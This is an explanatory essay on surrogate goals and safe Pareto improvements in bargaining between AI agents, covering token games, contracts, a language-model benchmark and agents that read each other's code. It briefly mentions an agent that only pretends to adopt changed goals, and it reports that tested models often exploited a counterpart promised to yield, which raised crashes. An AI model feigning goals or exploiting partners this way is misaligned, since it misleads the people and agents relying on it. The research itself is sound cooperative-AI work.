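The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have fought, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and nothing else changes. Each country can therefore see that the new instructions can't leave it worse off, even if it doesn't know how likely a fight is. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they fight one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

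The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is always worse than another. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of each side's payoffs. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones. Otherwise, Aliceland could send an army against an unarmed Bobbesia and get a payoff of 5.

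### Can the other side believe it?

If Alice suspects that Bob's agent doesn't care about burned money, she will go back to threatening ads. She has reason to be suspicious, because an agent that only pretended to care could refuse every substitute threat without harming Bob. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) note in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that proving an agent follows changed goals seems to require a lot of insight into how it makes decisions. This may be possible with software, but seems out of reach when people make the decisions. The three-step method might be easier to verify than a fine-tuned model, since an inspector could see in the code that the last prompt contains only the rewritten threat. The inspector would still need proof that Bob runs that code.

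Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose an alternative that requires only promises others can check afterwards. In their example, two countries claim the same new sea route, and each can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets −10. Both countries may expect close to 5, but no outcome gives them more than 7 in total, so they can't agree on a single deal.

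They can still agree to play a token game. Each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and both promise to act according to the two words written. The promised actions turn every payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so 5 stays at 5, 0 becomes 2 and −10 becomes −4. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 instead of −4, which doesn't fit their formula.) This is the original game on a different scale, and neither country has to change its goals. But war is still possible when both write "navy". If the countries reach −4 by mixing war with joint announcements, they fight half the time in that case, whereas the new instructions in the desert game remove war completely.

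### More threats and higher demands

Alice would make more threats if the substitute threat cost her less to carry out than the original. Suppose that running negative ads also costs her $50 in lost reputation, while burning her own money doesn't hurt her reputation. She then gains $60 on average by threatening to run ads but $80 by threatening to burn $100. Bob could have his agent respond only to threats to burn $150, but he would need to know how much Alice values her reputation. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models this kind of uncertainty, and *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, also by Baumann, describes private information as one of two key obstacles.

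The owner may also become more aggressive. In the desert game, if the representatives acted on the real payoffs in the last column, each would always demand the desert, because demanding it brings 1 instead of 0 if the other side also demands it, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side doesn't. This would do no harm between two countries that follow the new instructions, but always demanding the desert could start a war with a country that doesn't follow them.

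The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that the arrangement must not affect what an agent demands, and it considers two versions of this requirement. The weaker version requires the agent to make the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part. The stronger version also requires that the agent would have made the same demand if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would refuse to take part. An agent that always demands 60% meets the weaker version, but it fails the stronger one if it would have demanded only 50% had it known about the refusal.

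It may help if Bob gives his agent the surrogate goal before anyone decides what to demand, because the agent that sets the demands will then want to avoid provoking the substitute threat. A developer could accidentally prevent this by strictly forbidding an AI system to change its own goals.

### The split stays as unfair as before

A surrogate goal reduces the harm when bargaining fails, without making the deal fairer. Bob's agent still leaves the market 60% of the time. If Aliceland always demands the desert and Bobbesia never does, the payoffs are (2, 0) with or without the new instructions. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts this as an advantage, because the two sides can reduce the harm from conflict without first agreeing on a standard of fairness or on how flexible to be about it.

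The benefits of a safe improvement can be lopsided. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies token games in which the players can also pay each other. One example is asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, which a token game can't improve without payments. The outcomes (4, 1) and (2, 2) are already on the Pareto frontier, and a change of scale that keeps both fixed must keep every other outcome fixed too.

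With payments, the players can keep (4, 1), turn (2, 2) into (3, 2) and turn the failed outcome (0, 0) into (2, 0). For example, they can reach (3, 2) if both go to concert B and player 1 then pays player 2 one unit. Player 2 never does worse than before, so the change is safe, but player 1 gets the entire gain. No other safe token game with payments would give player 2 a gain either.

When several safe improvements are available, the sides may have to bargain over which one to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an extra option in the desert game that lets Aliceland annex the desert peacefully when both sides demand it. Aliceland would prefer this version, while Bobbesia would prefer the original. They reply that a side can accept whichever improvement the other proposes and still do no worse than it would without one.

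### Enforceable contracts and readable policies

A binding contract could forbid harmful threats or fix the split, but the sides must first agree on its terms, which is hard if each expects to get its favourite outcome without one. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to contracts and other mechanisms in 1,535 scenarios based on risks from AI. Without any of these mechanisms, six models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff about 62% of the time. Contracts raised this by only 3 percentage points, while a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each side raised it by 31.

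In the scenarios based on Chicken, contracts increased the share of crashes from 6% to 38%. When a model read in its prompt that the other side would swerve, it often drove straight. An enforced contract would have made both sides swerve, but these contracts were only text added to the prompt. The result is therefore evidence about how models react to a promised agreement, but it reveals little about how well real enforcement would work.

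Software agents could also let each other read their policies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an owner could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both owners submit this program, the programs cooperate even in a single round, and neither owner gains by switching to a different one.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* why it is hard in practice for an agent to base its policy on another agent's program. Checking whether two programs match fails if they differ even trivially, and no general method can work out what every possible program will do. Neural networks are harder still, because their policies consist of millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret. Lin and colleagues instead write each policy as source code. A language model reads the opponent's code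 and repeatedly revises its own, using results from trial games and automatic checks for errors. The method worked in several simple coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, but these results are weak evidence about agents that want different splits.

In theory, programs that can read each other's code can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its security level. Both concerts in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky meet this condition, as with Godfather, so the players still have to settle which one to attend. But reading each other's code can help them enforce a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues' proof that players would choose to renegotiate assumes that each program can verify how the other would have acted in different circumstances. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether an owner could avoid this requirement by showing that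 its agent has a surrogate goal and letting that agent do all the bargaining.
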